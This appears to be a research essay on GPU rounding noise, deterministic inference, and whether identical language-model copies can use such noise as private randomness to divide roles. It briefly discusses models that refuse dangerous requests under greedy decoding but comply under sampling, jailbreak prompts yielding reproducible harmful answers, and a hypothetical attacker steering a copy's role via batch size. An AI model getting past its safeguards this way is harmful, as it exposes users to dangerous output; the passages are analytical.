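The paper's own system, ReproFuse, makes the GPUs produce identical results in the layers that do most of the arithmetic. It avoids tensor cores, whose internal rounding varies between GPU generations, and uses a simpler instruction for which an international standard specifies the exact result. It splits and orders each sum based only on the dimensions of the matrices. In a test of seven matrix multiplications, ReproFuse gave identical bits on all three GPUs every time, while LayerCast never did. In full runs, the texts matched in eleven of the twelve combinations. In the twelfth, the text differed on one problem out of more than a thousand, because of an exact tie and an attention kernel that ReproFuse does not replace. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

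ReproFuse also avoids *autotuning*, in which software times several kernels on the local GPU and keeps the fastest. The same search chose the same settings on all three GPUs for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating it on a single GPU changed the choice for one shape, because two candidates were almost equally fast and their timings varied. Random physical variation in timing could therefore lead two identical servers to choose different kernels at startup, though every copy on one server would then use the same kernels.

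The standard prompt template for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date, which nearly spoiled the measurements because runs on either side of midnight had different prompts. This difference alone made up to 37.6% of problems diverge when the texts would otherwise have matched. Copies of this model that start on different days are therefore not strictly identical, even if their users type the same words.

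Agreement across GPU counts is important for reinforcement learning, since the trainer often keeps each matrix multiplication on one GPU while the inference engine splits it among several. The fixed order of addition in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses this case. Zhao and colleagues describe it as a single tree. With eight partial sums, for example, the tree could be

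((s₁ + s₂) + (s₃ + s₄)) + ((s₅ + s₆) + (s₇ + s₈)).

One GPU can compute the whole expression, two can each compute one half, or four can each compute one of the inner pairs. The grouping is the same in every case, so the results are identical bit for bit.

### The case against determinism

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that determinism is the wrong goal. They argue that a language model represents a probability distribution over answers, and that reducing it to one fixed answer per prompt hides what the model can do and how it can fail. They report that tests with a single greedy answer miss abilities that appear when a model gets several attempts, as well as failures that appear when the prompt is reworded. Methods that sample many lines of reasoning and take a vote lose their advantage if every line is the same. Safety tests that use only greedy decoding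 can miss rare answers, since a model that refuses a dangerous request under greedy decoding may comply in a small share of sampled answers.

These are good reasons not to judge a model by one answer, but they are objections to greedy decoding and fixed seeds more than to repeatable arithmetic. On a deterministic server, a tester can send the same request with 1,000 different seeds. If a harmful answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each time, the tester has about a 63% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and can then reproduce it exactly by reusing its seed. Developers already use seeds this way for reinforcement learning.

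Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical noise, and they want variation to reflect the model's uncertainty rather than the noise. Rounding errors reflect that uncertainty poorly because they can make the model choose a less likely token only when the top candidates are nearly tied, whereas sampling at temperature 1 chooses each token with the probability the model assigns it.

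Gond and colleagues also point out that once an attacker finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, a deterministic server will give the same harmful answer every time, even if it samples with a fixed seed. They prefer to make determinism optional for each request, partly because creative work benefits from variation.

### What a deterministic server does to identical copies

On a server with full batch invariance, copies with the same prompt and seed write identical text, however busy the server is. A team of agents might have divided its work successfully for months because rounding led the copies to reason differently. If the operator then switches on deterministic mode, the copies will all choose the same job, even though the model and prompt haven't changed. Customers of a hosted model don't control that setting.

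Copies with different seeds still differ under these modes, but someone has to supply the seeds, because SGLang's deterministic mode otherwise gives every request the same one. Both engines leave the mode off by default, and the slowdown has been a good reason to keep it off. Detent's overhead is 4 to 17%, which makes that reason much weaker, especially for companies that already need bitwise-identical results for reinforcement learning.

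## Whether the noise differs independently between copies

On a server without a deterministic mode, rounding can make identical copies diverge. To count as private randomness, the noise must also be unpredictable, independent between copies, in effect by the time a copy chooses its role, and outside anyone else's control. A separate coin toss by each copy meets all four conditions.

Ordinary users can't predict rounding noise because they can't see the batch. Someone who knows the state of the server can predict it better, because the cause is, as Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty put it, "not stochastic, but numerical". In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), all 34 repeated calls to a server that the researchers controlled gave bit-identical results. On a hosted model behind a proxy, none of four did, although the request and the seed were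 the same. The service may have discarded the seed, so rounding is only one possible explanation.

Independence means that the noise in one copy reveals nothing about the noise in another. If X₁ and X₂ are the roles that two copies end up in, then

P(X₁ = a and X₂ = b) = P(X₁ = a) · P(X₂ = b)

for all roles a and b. This is more than a division of labour strictly needs. Numbered copies are completely dependent on each other and divide the work perfectly. The harmful kind of dependence is a tendency to do the same thing, and copies have that tendency whenever their batches are alike.

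The noise also has to change the output at the step where a copy chooses its role. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compared prompts that ran alone with the same prompts in a batch of 50, on one GPU in BF16. The largest change in any logit averaged 0.28, but the top token changed on only 1.0% of prompts. If copies must name their job in the first word, noise of this size will hardly ever make them name different jobs.

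How rounding does on independence depends mostly on where the copies run.

| Where two copies run | What differs between them | Difference in rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Same batch, same step | Position in the batch | None with most kernels |
| Different batches on one server | Batch size and text lengths | At some steps |
| Equally loaded replicas | Batch size at any given moment | At some steps |
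| Different GPU types | Kernels and circuits | At most steps, and the same every time |
| Idle servers, one request at a time | Nothing | None |

### Copies that share every batch

Suppose a server puts two copies into the same batch at every step. Let X be the batch, with the copies in positions 1 and 2, and let P be the permutation that swaps these positions. The copies have equal inputs, so the swap changes nothing, and PX = X. A position-invariant kernel satisfies Fₙ(PX) = P Fₙ(X), so here

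Fₙ(X) = P Fₙ(X).

The results in positions 1 and 2 are therefore identical in every bit, including any rounding error. Under greedy decoding, both copies pick the same token, store the same keys and values, and start the next pass in the same state. This is Angluin's argument about processors on a ring, applied to GPU kernels.

So rounding noise is weakest when copies start together, which is the natural way to start a team from one instruction. Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing this. On three large models, their system gave a request identical output wherever it sat in a batch of fixed shape, but they had switched off or replaced the kernels that depend on position. The claim that copies sharing a batch on an ordinary server match in every bit is inferred from the properties of the kernels and has not been tested.

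The position-dependent kernels could give identical copies different results. With ring all-reduce on four GPUs, the software cuts the results for eight copies into four blocks, so in the simplest layout each block holds two copies. Copies 1 and 2 then share one order of addition, and copies 3 and 4 share another. With two GPUs this can't happen. Split-KV attention and stream-K matrix multiplication, the other two exceptions, could also produce different results for identical requests.

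Another exception is that some mixture-of-experts models limit how many tokens one expert may process per pass. Identical copies send their tokens to the same experts. If an expert's limit is six tokens and eight copies each send it one, two copies' tokens must go to another expert or skip that step, which changes those copies' logits far more than rounding does. Cankaya found no effect from neighbouring requests' text, but measured only the first request in each batch. If experts accept tokens in order, that request would be the last to lose its place. No experiment has tested whether any of these exceptions leads identical copies to take different roles.

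Copies that start together do not always stay synchronized. Suppose ten copies each have a 3,000-token prompt, on a server that processes at most 8,192 tokens per pass and has prefix caching off. The first pass covers two whole prompts and most of a third. Copies 1 and 2 can then start generating, while copy 3 must wait for a second pass to process the rest of its prompt. Splitting the prompt this way can change how the sums in attention are grouped. The key-value cache preserves any resulting numerical differences, as Gond and colleagues note, so one unequal pass could leave copies 1 and 3 with slightly different logits even if they share every later batch.

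### Different batches, replicas and idle servers

Copies in different batches on one server often get different rounding, but some still write the same text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* repeated its batch test five times, each time running one prompt in five batch contexts. Qwen3-8B wrote the same text in all of them, without the split at token 58 seen earlier. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B each produced two distinct texts, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b produced 3.8 on average. With only one prompt per model, these counts are weak evidence of how the models compare, but they show that changing the batch does not always change the text.

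Two copies in batches of different sizes may still get the same noise, partly because engines round batch sizes up. To save time, an engine records the full sequence of GPU operations for certain batch sizes in advance, then pads each batch to the next recorded size. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a batch of 31 tokens is padded to 32. Copies in batches of 25 and 31 may therefore use the same matrix-multiplication kernels with the same reduction order.

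*Replicas*, servers with the same hardware and software that share a service's traffic, often process batches of different sizes at the same moment, even when their average load is equal. Suppose the number of requests on each of two replicas follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent arrivals, with an average of 20. The two numbers are equal only about 6% of the time. If both replicas pad their batches to the next multiple of 8, the padded sizes match about 46% of the time. Attention also depends on the lengths of the texts, so the replicas' computations probably match less often than that.

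Of the five arrangements in the table, replicas with separate, fluctuating traffic come closest to private randomness, because each copy's noise depends on requests unrelated to those affecting the other copy. But a load balancer that sends new requests to the less busy server makes the batches more alike. Heavy traffic does too, because a server that always runs at its maximum batch size has almost as little variation as an empty one.

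An idle server provides no noise. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Patient, Different Order*, using clinical questions and compressed versions of two small models on a single consumer GPU. With greedy decoding, they sent the same request 20 times for each of twelve combinations of model, question and seed setting. When they sent the requests one at a time, all 20 texts were identical in every combination. With other traffic on the server, four of the twelve combinations produced more than one text. The test compared only the wording of single answers, and the researchers did not observe rounding change a medical order.

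Two copies on two idle servers of the same kind should also match, since Cankaya got identical results from separate cards of one GPU model. If ten copies start together on one idle server, their own requests create traffic, but all ten share that traffic.

Batch-invariant kernels remove all of these differences between batches. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a set of such kernels for both training and inference, with negligible overhead when the model generates text.

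### Fixed differences and fresh noise

Copies can also write different text because they run on different types of GPU. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, inference software selects different matrix-multiplication kernels on each type, and the resulting rounding differences can change which tokens the model outputs. But the kernels and circuits of each type stay the same from run to run. If the batches match as well, the copy on the A100 and the copy on the H100 each repeat their own text on every run, and the two texts may or may not differ.

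Software settings can have the same effect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* ran 256 math problems through Qwen3-8B with two attention libraries, FlashAttention and FlashInfer. Switching libraries changed the text on 52 to 55% of problems, while repeated runs with the same library differed on only 0.86%. The switch also changed 39.1% of texts from a Llama model and 43.0% from a Mistral model. A company whose servers run different software versions may therefore see many differences between copies, even though each copy's text rarely changes when the same problem is run again.

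A fixed difference of this kind acts as an unplanned label. A rule can tie a planned label, such as a number in the prompt, to a job, but no rule ties the H100 to job A, and the copies usually can't tell which GPU they run on. The difference helps only if the two texts happen to end in different choices. The same copy then gets the same job every time, which may be unfair or wasteful if one job is much harder. If both texts end in the same choice, restarting the copies with the same prompt produces the same clash.

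Suppose two copies attempt 100 tasks, and a numerical difference between them leads them to take different jobs half the time, a generous estimate for rounding. If the noise is new on each attempt, the copies divide half of the remaining tasks each time, leaving about 3 undivided after five attempts, whereas a fixed difference leaves the same 50 undivided every time.

Fixed differences can also look like fresh noise. Prejzner (2026) tested three Polish language models on tasks that involve calling software tools, in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*. Ten of the tasks came in pairs with identical prompts, and Prejzner ran them at temperature 0 with weights compressed to six levels. Of the 180 pairs, 100 gave identical output. In 43 of the other 80, the outputs differed from the agent's first step.

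Prejzner suggests that this apparent randomness may instead reflect where in a run the model receives a prompt. When Prejzner later reran a different set of tasks as a control, all 80 trajectories came out exactly as before, even with a new graphics driver and a new version of CUDA. The pattern resembles the effect of cached conversations that Patodiya measured, although Prejzner did not identify the cause. If it holds for the paired tasks too, the order in which copies start is another unplanned label. Two copies could then differ in every run, but repeating the run in the same order would give them no new chance of success.

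Researchers can distinguish fresh noise from a fixed difference by running the whole team several times and recording which copy takes which job. Fresh noise changes the assignment from run to run, whereas a fixed difference gives the same assignment until someone changes the hardware, the software or the starting order.

### How other users affect the noise

Anyone who sends requests to a server can change the rounding of other people's copies by making the batches larger. Thinking Machines Lab notes that servers running models on CPUs or Google's TPUs depend on load in the same way as those using GPUs. In Cankaya's experiments the text of the other requests never mattered, so an outsider's influence comes from the number of requests and, on servers that mix prefill with decode, their lengths.

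Removing the noise would be easier than controlling it. An outsider could keep a server full, which would hold its batches near the maximum size and make copies there differ less often. To give a copy a particular job, an attacker would need the copy's prompt, the model's weights, and a machine with the same GPU type and software. The attacker could then run the prompt at many batch sizes and find one at which the near tie gives the desired job. On the real server, the batch would have to reach that size at the right token, and other customers' requests would interfere. The operator wouldn't have this problem, because it controls the scheduler and can read the batch size. These attacks follow from how the kernels work, but no experiment has tested them.

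Ordinary changes in traffic are a more likely problem. Copies that diverge during a busy afternoon may choose the same role at three in the morning, when each copy runs alone. Itai and Rodeh's worst-case assumption about schedules makes sense here too, because copies that diverged on average over last week's traffic may not diverge under tonight's.

The noise also differs from a private coin in that it isn't secret. Cankaya proposes using rounding errors as a fingerprint, which an inspector could use to check a company's claims about its GPU type, software and batch sizes. However, copies that divide work in good faith don't need secrecy.

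### Collecting hardware noise on purpose

Engineers who want random bits from a chip look for the race conditions that inference kernels avoid. *Software Random Number Generation Based on Race Conditions* (Colesa, Tudoran and Banescu, 2008) describes a generator in which several threads repeatedly read, modify and rewrite one shared variable without coordination. If two threads read 5 and add 1, both write 6, and one addition is lost. The final value depends on how the operating system happens to interleave the threads.

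Pyo and Lee (2014), in *GPUs as high‐performance random sources*, similarly generate random bits with parallel threads that execute atomic instructions, producing hundreds of megabits per second on a consumer graphics card. Another GPU design feeds the chip's unpredictable behaviour into chaotic maps, formulas in which a tiny change soon leads to a completely different result. Text generation also enlarges small differences, but under greedy decoding this happens only once the two most likely tokens are nearly tied.

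Ordinary processors also have usable noise. A 2016 talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM presented a random-number generator that collects tiny differences in the timing of instructions. Its simplest form needs a few dozen lines of code and no special privileges. It produced about 1,000 bits per second on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, and 35,000 on a desktop processor.

Raw noise is seldom evenly distributed. As Denker (2021), in *Generating a Random Distribution*, explains, a hardware generator starts with a fluctuating physical signal and processes it to remove the bias. To know how much randomness there is to extract, designers use *min-entropy*,

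H∞ = −log₂(p_max),

where p_max is the probability of the most likely outcome. A fair coin has 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 75% of the time has about 0.42. The measure is deliberately pessimistic. Consider a source that outputs zero half the time and otherwise a random 20-bit number. Its average information is about 11 bits, but its min-entropy is only about 1 bit, and two independent sources of this kind would both output zero a quarter of the time.

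The Feynman experiment gives a rough estimate of how much randomness rounding produces. At token 103, 992 of 1,000 runs agreed, so the min-entropy was about 0.012 bits. For the whole text of 1,000 tokens, the most common version appeared 78 times, so the min-entropy was about 3.7 bits. Even 3.7 bits overstates the randomness a team of copies can use, because it measures how uncertain one text is by itself, and the copies need one text to be uncertain *given* the other. If two copies share every batch and get identical logits, that conditional min-entropy is zero, however much the texts vary from day to day.

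The US standards agency NIST describes how to test hardware noise in SP 800-90B (2018). A laboratory records at least a million raw values. If the values may depend on one another, it applies ten estimates of min-entropy and uses the lowest. It also restarts the source 1,000 times, records 1,000 values after each restart, and compares them across restarts. The restart test detects a source that looks random within any one session but starts every session the same way. The equivalent for inference would be to launch many copies together, repeatedly, and compare what they write at the same step.

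The standard also requires *health tests* that run while the source is in use. One raises an alarm if the same value appears too many times in a row. For a false-alarm rate of about one in a million, the limit is

1 + ⌈20/H⌉

repetitions, where H is the claimed min-entropy per value and the brackets mean rounding up. A source with 1 bit per value may therefore repeat itself 20 times but not 21. The other test counts how often one value recurs within a longer window. Inference servers have no such alarm for rounding noise, so a team that relies on it gets no warning when the noise disappears. And both tests examine a single source, so two sources that produce the same random-looking sequence would pass.

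In 1951, John von Neumann devised a simple method for removing bias from random bits. It reads the raw bits two at a time, outputs 0 for the pair 01 and 1 for the pair 10, and discards 00 and 11. If each bit is 1 with probability p, independently of the others, then 01 and 10 both have probability p(1 − p), so the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Discarding pairs makes the method slow. With p = 0.8%, the share of Feynman runs that wrote "New York City", one fair bit would take about 126 raw bits on average.

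The method fails if successive bits depend on each other. Suppose each bit is the opposite of the previous one 90% of the time. Zeros and ones are still equally common, but after the pair 01 the next pair is usually 01 again. Each output bit then equals the one before it about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a fair coin. Successive batch sizes probably also depend on each other, since most requests stay on a server for many passes.

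Dependence *between* copies is worse, because no processing can remove it. Two copies that start with the same raw bits and apply the same method get the same output. Von Neumann's method also fails if a fixed hardware difference makes one copy's raw bits all 0 and the other's all 1, because each copy discards every pair of its bits.

A language model could not easily apply such methods to its own rounding, because the software passes it the chosen tokens, not a list of logits or a record of how the GPU computed them. The noise leaves no trace in a copy's text unless it flips a token. Even then, the text contains just the resulting answer, such as "New York City", with nothing to show that most other copies wrote "Queens". The key-value cache also holds traces of earlier rounding, but they affect the copy only through further tiny changes in its logits.

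A prompt could still use a flipped token to give copies different jobs. It could ask each copy to write a few hundred words, count them, and take job A if the total is even and job B if it is odd. One changed word early on could then lead to a different job, even if both texts favour the same job. No experiment has tested this with rounding as the only source of difference, and models often miscount. The rule would also fail to separate copies that shared every batch, since they would write the same words and reach the same total.

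## How much randomness a division of labour needs

Suppose rounding did give each copy its own independent noise. Whether that would be enough depends on how evenly the noise spread the copies over the jobs. Take two copies and two jobs, and let each copy independently take the less likely job with probability p. Either copy can be the one that takes it, so they take different jobs with probability

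q = 2p(1 − p).

Suppose the copies learn when they have clashed and choose again with fresh randomness. If they take different roles with probability q in each round, they clash r times in a row with probability (1 − q)^r and need 1/q rounds on average. With even odds, q is one half, so they need 2 rounds on average, and 7 rounds are enough 99% of the time.

The split that Thinking Machines Lab found at token 103 of its Feynman texts is far less even, with 992 runs on one side and 8 on the other. If a prompt tied job A to "Queens" and job B to "New York City", p would be 0.008 and q about 1.6%. Two copies would need 63 rounds on average to take different jobs, and 288 rounds for a 99% chance of doing so. Each copy would generate about 103 tokens per round, or about 6,500 tokens on average. If the copies tossed coins instead, they would need an average of two tosses each.

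The min-entropy of this split is only 0.012 bits, against 3.7 bits for the whole texts. Two independent copies match with probability Σpᵢ², which always lies between p_max² and p_max, where p_max is the probability of the most common outcome. A high min-entropy means a low p_max, so it guarantees that the copies seldom match. The Feynman counts narrow the range further, because they include 80 distinct texts and the most common appears in 78 of 1,000 runs. Two runs picked at random therefore write the same text between 1.7% and 7.2% of the time.

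### Different words, same job

Those 3.7 bits measure variation in wording, but copies that produce different texts may still take the same job. If a prompt assigned jobs by Feynman's birthplace, "Queens, New York" and "New York City" would lead to the same job, because Queens is part of New York City. All 1,000 runs would then take that job, and the min-entropy of the job choice would be zero.

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of difference on older models. They ran each question ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, then counted how often all ten texts matched and how often all ten final answers did. One task asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, so it has two possible answers, like a choice between two jobs. GPT-4o wrote ten identical texts for 46% of these 250 questions but gave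 ten identical answers to all but one. On 100 college mathematics questions with four options each, it never wrote the same text ten times, and all ten answers matched on only half the questions. They also found that answers were generally steadier where a model was more accurate, so copies would probably split least over an easy choice of job.

The same gap appears in practical work. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that outputs differed as strings in about 1 to 7% of cases, although a language model judged more than 99% of outputs equivalent. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), agents that call software tools produced exactly matching final texts less than 5% of the time, even when they had made the same sequence of calls.

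An agent's actions also vary between runs of the same task. Over 8,000 agent runs, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found an average of 2.3 distinct action sequences per task for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. But two agents that search in different orders may still be doing the same job.

Software outside the model could apply the even-or-odd rule described earlier to a hash of each text instead of its word count. A hash is a number that changes completely if one word changes, so copies with different texts would take different jobs half the time. With independent texts as varied as the Feynman ones, two copies would take different jobs 46 to 49% of the time, nearly as often as with coin tosses. But an operator who can add such software could more easily give each copy a random number.

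### The limit for many copies and many jobs

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan and colleagues prove an upper limit for N copies that choose among K jobs, where K is at least N. Let pₖ be the probability that a copy takes job k. Identical copies have the same pₖ for each job and choose independently.

Pick any set of N jobs. The copies can cover it in N! ways, and each way has a probability equal to the product of the N jobs' probabilities. The chance that all copies take different jobs is therefore

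P = N! · e_N(p),

where e_N(p) is the sum of these products over all sets of N jobs.

To find the distribution that makes P largest, hold all the probabilities fixed except those of two jobs, i and j. Each product contains both pᵢ and pⱼ, one of them, or neither, so

e_N = A·pᵢpⱼ + B·(pᵢ + pⱼ) + C,

where A, B and C depend only on the other jobs. Now replace pᵢ and pⱼ with their average. Their sum stays the same, and their product rises unless they were already equal. A is positive whenever the copies have any chance of covering N jobs, so the swap improves every uneven distribution that could work at all. The best distribution must be the even one, with pₖ = 1/K. The number of sets is K!/(N!(K − N)!), and each product is 1/K^N, which gives

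P_max = (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

Yuan and colleagues reach the same result with a standard theorem, Maclaurin's inequality. The formula also gives the probability that N people all have different birthdays, which is known as the birthday problem. *A generalization of the Birthday problem and the chromatic polynomial* (2011) notes that, in the same way, shared birthdays become more likely if births are spread unevenly over the year.

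Three copies that choose among three jobs with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% all pick different jobs 18% of the time (6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2). With equal probabilities, this rises to 22%, which is the maximum for any model, prompt or temperature as long as the copies draw independently from the same distribution.

Yuan and colleagues apply the limit to a game in which two agents must take eight targets. A target counts only if exactly one agent selects it, so a perfect team finishes in four steps. In the first step, the agents differ with probability at most 7/8. Two fewer targets remain after each success, so the chance of four successes in a row is at most

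7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27.

This figure assumes that the copies still share one distribution after their first success, but they don't have to. If one copy has taken the red ball and the other the blue one, and both know it, they can use the balls as labels. For example, whoever took the ball listed earlier could take the first half of what is left. If both copies worked out this rule, they would finish in four steps 7/8 of the time, because randomness would have to separate them only once.

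Even without such a rule, copies that chose among the remaining targets with equal probability would finish within the game's ten-step limit 98% of the time. In the experiment, unlabelled copies sampling at temperature 1 did so only 11.3% of the time, so their choices were probably far from even.

The limit assumes that copies have identical probabilities, but rounding can make those probabilities slightly different. For two jobs and separate draws, the best possible chance of differing is then (1 + D²)/2, where D is the total variation distance between the two copies' distributions. The larger of the rounding effects estimated earlier, a D of 1.7%, raises the limit from 50% to 50.01%. Yuan and colleagues prove that copies can be certain to differ only if D is 1, meaning that no job is open to both. Labels that tie each copy to different jobs achieve this.

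### One attempt or several

If ten copies get only one attempt to divide ten jobs, they will all pick different jobs at most 0.036% of the time, however good their randomness is. How much this matters depends on what happens when two copies pick the same job. If they merely duplicate each other's work, a given job goes undone only when none of the ten copies picks it, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. On average, 6.5 of the ten jobs still get done.

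Feedback changes the table's figures far more than more random bits would. The table assumes equal numbers of copies and jobs, even odds, and new, independent randomness in every round.

| Copies and jobs | Chance that one round divides all the work | Average rounds if any clash makes everyone start over | Average rounds if a copy alone on a job keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 22% | 4.5 | 2.6 |
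| 5 | 3.8% | 26 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.036% | 2,756 | 4.8 |

In the last column, copies that clashed choose again among the jobs still open, so they need to know which jobs are taken, not just that they clashed. A shared list of claimed jobs would be enough.

### Choosing one volunteer

Some tasks, such as sending an email or restarting a server, need exactly one copy to act. Hofstadter's *Platonia dilemma* (June 1983, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas*, 1985) has this form. A trillionaire writes to twenty excellent reasoners who can't contact one another. Anyone who sends a telegram within 48 hours wins a billion dollars, but only if nobody else sends one. If they all decide by pure reasoning, they reach the same decision, so either all twenty send a telegram or none does, and nobody wins.

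Hofstadter's solution is for each player to roll a die and send the telegram with probability p. Exactly one of N players then acts with probability

Np(1 − p)^(N−1).

The derivative of this expression is N(1 − p)^(N−2)(1 − Np), which is zero at p = 1/N. With twenty players and p = 1/20, exactly one acts 38% of the time, nobody acts 36% of the time, and several act 26% of the time. For very large groups, the chance that exactly one acts falls only to 1/e, about 37%. If the twenty players could see the result and try again until exactly one acted, they would need 2.65 rounds on average, close to the 2.44 phases of Itai and Rodeh's leader election.

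Many people objected that a player who rolls badly has nothing to lose by sending the telegram anyway. Hofstadter replies that such a player never really decided to follow the die. The objection is even weaker for identical copies, because about nineteen of the twenty roll badly and are then in the same situation, so second thoughts that lead one to act will lead them all to act. Hofstadter suggests a button that rolls the die and immediately sends the telegram or blocks it for good, so that nobody can reconsider. Ordinary software could do this for copies of a model.

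Choosing a volunteer takes little randomness from each copy. If a copy acts with a probability of one in twenty, its choice has a min-entropy of only 0.07 bits. The lopsided split at token 103, where "New York City" has a probability of 0.8%, or 1 in 125, would be close to ideal for a team of 125 copies. If "New York City" meant "act" and the noise were independent across copies, exactly one copy would act 37% of the time. With twenty copies, the figure would be 14%, because usually none would act.

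### Long random names

If copies can compare what they have drawn, they can avoid most clashes by drawing from a much larger set. Each copy draws a random name of b bits and posts it where the others can read it. The copies sort the names, and the one with the lowest takes the first job, the next takes the second, and so on. This fails only if two names are equal. Each pair of copies matches with probability 2^−b, and N copies form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so

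P(any match) ≤ N(N − 1) / 2^(b+1).

If 100 copies each pick a random 64-bit name, the chance that any two pick the same one is about 4,950/2⁶⁴, or 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. Much shorter names are enough for most purposes. To keep the risk below one in a million, each name needs 20 bits for two copies, 26 for ten, and 33 for 100.

Long names don't help unless the copies can compare them. A copy that sees only its own name has to use it to pick one of K jobs by a fixed rule that all copies share. At best, the rule spreads the names evenly over the jobs, so the copies can do no better than the limit for independent choices.

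The names also have to come from a random number generator. Irregular, a security company, asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations at temperature 0.7 (*Vibe Password Generation*). Standard calculators rated such a password at about 100 bits, but the 50 answers contained only 30 different passwords, and one appeared 18 times, which puts the min-entropy at about 1.5 bits. If ten copies made up names this way, at most 8% of teams would have ten different names. At temperature 1, the highest setting the service allows, the same password still came up twice in ten answers.

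### What correlation does to these figures

Copies that tend to receive the same noise succeed less often than the independent copies assumed in these figures, and need more rounds. Suppose that in a share c of rounds, all copies get identical noise and make the same choice, and that they are independent in the rest. The chance of success in each round is multiplied by 1 − c, and the average number of rounds, if everyone starts over after a failure, is divided by 1 − c. If c is one half, two copies with even odds differ 25% of the time instead of 50%, twenty players produce a single volunteer 19% of the time instead of 38%, and the Feynman split takes an average of 126 rounds instead of 63.

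Retries can't help copies that share every batch from beginning to end. If 10% of two-copy teams do so, the share of teams that still clash after r rounds with even odds is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)^r,

which never falls below 10%. Long names have the same weakness. If two copies' generators start in the same state once in a million times, their names match at least that often, however long they are.

Sharing randomness, even just in pairs, can make success impossible. If the twenty players in the Platonia dilemma rolled ten dice, with each die shared by two players, the number of telegrams would always be even. Nobody could win, because winning requires exactly one telegram.

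Fraigniaud and colleagues show that private channels between the copies can sometimes let such a group elect a leader. Suppose all copies on one server share the same noise, while different servers have independent noise. Three copies on one server and two on another could not elect a leader by writing on a common board, because no copy has a noise source to itself. With private channels, each of the two copies can pair up with one of the three, and the unpaired copy becomes the leader. With three copies on each server, every copy would find a partner, so this method would not produce a leader. In general, private channels are enough if the numbers of copies per source have no common divisor greater than 1. Otherwise, the channels can be numbered so that no method ever elects a single leader.

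## What happens when identical language-model agents must choose different roles

If two copies choose independently among eight equally likely targets, they pick different ones seven times in eight. Copies of a real model do so much less often, because they tend to prefer the same option. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure how often copies take different roles. They were designed to study prompts, labels or sampling rather than rounding noise, though one contains possible signs of it.

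In DivvyBench, a game that Yuan and colleagues introduced in *Theory of Scene*, two agents choose among eight targets. Both agents run on the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which vLLM serves on four H100 GPUs. The targets are coloured balls on a table, areas for drones to survey, or places to search in an apartment. At each step both agents see the same list, and each names a target or waits. They act at the same time and can't exchange messages, but afterwards each sees what the other did.

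The game has three versions. In the competitive version, a target counts only if exactly one agent names it, so the agents must divide the work. In the cooperative version, a target counts only if both agents name it in the same step. The mixed version has four targets of each kind. A team succeeds if it takes all eight targets within ten steps. One agent working alone would need eight steps, so a team that fails the competitive version does worse than a single agent. Each version ran for 150 episodes.

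### One bit of difference against any amount of sampling

Before each choice, the agents in the main test write a few sentences of reasoning. Their instructions are to work out whether a target has to be shared or divided, order the targets, and take a share of that order according to their role. Yuan and colleagues kept these instructions fixed and varied only the temperature and the words that distinguish the agents.

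| What distinguishes the agents | Temperature | Competitive: success | Competitive: steps that took nothing | Mixed: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.7% | 80.5% | 8.0% |
| Nothing | 0.7 | 12.7% | 53.1% | 28.0% |
| Nothing | 1.0 | 11.3% | 51.5% | 22.7% |
| "A0" and "A1" | 0 | 92.7% | 24.4% | 99.3% |
| "A0" and "A1" | 0.7 | 99.3% | 19.5% | 98.7% |
| "A0" and "A1" | 1.0 | 99.3% | 20.4% | 98.7% |
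| "Leader" and "Follower" | 0 | 100% | 9.3% | 100% |
| "Leader" and "Follower" | 0.7 | 99.3% | 15.4% | 99.3% |
| "Leader" and "Follower" | 1.0 | 99.3% | 15.1% | 98.0% |

With identical wording and no sampling, 1 of 150 competitive teams finished. With sampling, 19 finished at temperature 0.7 and 17 at temperature 1.0. With a label carrying one bit of information and no sampling, 139 or 150 finished. In the cooperative version, every team finished regardless of label or temperature.

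The labels' wording mattered even though both pairs carry one bit. A plausible reason is that "Leader" suggests who goes first more clearly than "A0" does. Sampling made up for the weaker label, perhaps because agents that had misjudged the division could reach a different answer at the next step. With the stronger label, sampling only added collisions.

When the agents were Leader and Follower but their instructions asked them only to reason about the scene and take the most useful action, 40.7% of competitive teams finished at temperature 0.7. Success under the same plain instructions varied widely by model, from 45.3% for Qwen3.5-9B and 48.7% for Gemma-4-26B to 92.7% for GPT-OSS-20B. How strongly copies favor one option therefore depends partly on the model, and a result from one model may not hold for another.

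### Identical agents that differed at temperature 0

Truly identical agents would waste every competitive step, taking nothing. At temperature 0 with identical wording, the agents wasted 80.5% of these steps, so they made different choices in the other 19.5%. In the mixed version, perfect copies could take only the four shared targets and would waste at least 60% of their steps. The real agents wasted 48.9%, and 12 of the 150 teams finished.

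Something other than labels or sampling must have separated them, and rounding is a good candidate. The published settings do not include vLLM's batch-invariant mode, so vLLM could have computed the two requests in batches of different sizes, or one agent could have reused cached data that the other had to compute. The model is also a mixture of experts, and the agents wrote several sentences before each choice, so rounding had many chances to change a reply.

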